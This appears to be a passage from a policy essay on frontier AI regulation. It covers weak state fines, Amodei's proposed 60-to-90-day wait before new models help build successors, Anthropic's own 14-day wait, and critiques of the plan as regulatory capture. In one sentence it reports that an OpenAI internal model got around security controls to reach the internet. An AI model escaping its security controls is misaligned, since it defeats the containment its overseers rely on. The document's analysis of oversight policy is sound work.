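The penalties are also small. New York's law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). That maximum is less than 0.2% of any covered developer's annual revenue. A fine could embarrass a developer, but it wouldn't put its permission to keep selling at risk.

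Governments also miss deadlines, as the EU's postponement shows. Schools and courts there will buy AI tools for at least another year before most of the duties for high-risk AI systems apply, and some of those tools will be hard to remove by then.

### What a 60 to 90 day wait could show

In November 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed stricter federal rules for frontier AI companies in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He opposes a general pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. He instead proposes risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, a "speed limit" on AI that improves AI, and control over how fast the frontier advances. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, government or licensed testers would have the power to block releases and internal training.

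The speed limit is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a developer can use a significantly more capable model to help build later ones. It doesn't delay sales to the public. It would directly cap how often a new model can speed up the next round of research. Even if all the other work took no time, a developer could complete only four to six rounds a year.

The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic has adopted its own wait, of only 14 days, before people trying to make models more capable can use a new model. Safety and security teams can use it from the start, which gives them a short lead. The wait caps the pace at 26 rounds a year, probably too loose a limit to slow anyone down much, though Amodei says the company may lengthen the wait.

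Anthropic also postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January. According to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026), OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security controls to reach the internet. Both companies acknowledge that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage, which helps explain why Anthropic chose 14 days for itself while recommending at least 60 for everyone.

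The waits Amodei proposes are short compared with past evidence lags. Among the 15 deployments with an estimate of impact, the median lag was about three years, twelve times the longest proposed wait. Even the fastest result, from Sierra Leone, took nine months. But most of a lag passes before anyone starts a study or while researchers are recruiting, and several useful trials took two months or less once they began.

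| Length of wait | What evaluators could learn | What they would still not know |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | Benchmark and alignment results; conspicuous faults | Almost any effect on learning, health or work |
| 60 days | How much time a tool saves, as in UCLA's two-month trial of scribes, but with no time left for analysis | Whether the benefit is large enough to matter, if the trial is small |
| 90 days | The result of an eight-week trial like Sierra Leone's, if participants are ready on the first day | Whether gains last; rare harms; outcomes such as graduation or deaths from cancer |

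Those trials need users outside the company. If the developer keeps the model in-house, evaluators can study only the developer's staff and systems. That may be enough to decide whether the model is safe to use in AI research, which is the purpose of the wait.

Three months can make a difference to that decision. Anthropic published its conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6 and automated research in February 2026, but METR didn't have good enough evidence to agree until May, long after a 14-day wait would have ended. Anthropic's slowness in finding the break-in weakens the case for a longer wait, because waiting would have helped only if someone had searched the company's files properly.

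A wait that ends on a fixed date also gives a developer little reason to look hard for problems. Drug companies often finished confirmatory trials late when they could keep selling in the meantime. A stronger rule would end the wait only after independent evaluators had completed specified tests with acceptable results. Amodei's proposal includes most of what such a rule needs, including testers who can block training, but somebody would still have to decide which results are acceptable.

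David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would benefit from rules written to restrain them. VandeHei and Allen quote him arguing that the costs are fixed, so big labs can absorb them, and that the rules would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

Fixed evaluation costs do weigh more heavily on smaller companies. A $5 million evaluation is 0.01% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion and 10% for one that takes in $50 million. But by Parekh's account the proposal covers only companies at or near the frontier, so most makers of small custom models would be exempt unless Congress broadened it. The cost would matter more for a new company trying to reach the frontier. Governments could reduce that burden by paying for some of the evaluations, which would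 also make sense because every buyer can use the results.

Amodei's company would have to follow the rules, and the essay argues that states should remain free to pass stricter ones in most areas. But a leading lab can still gain a commercial advantage from rules that cost its competitors more than they cost it.

Amodei first called for slower development in an essay on September 12. On September 29, the leading labs signed a voluntary agreement at the White House to police themselves. Eleven weeks after that essay, VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement.
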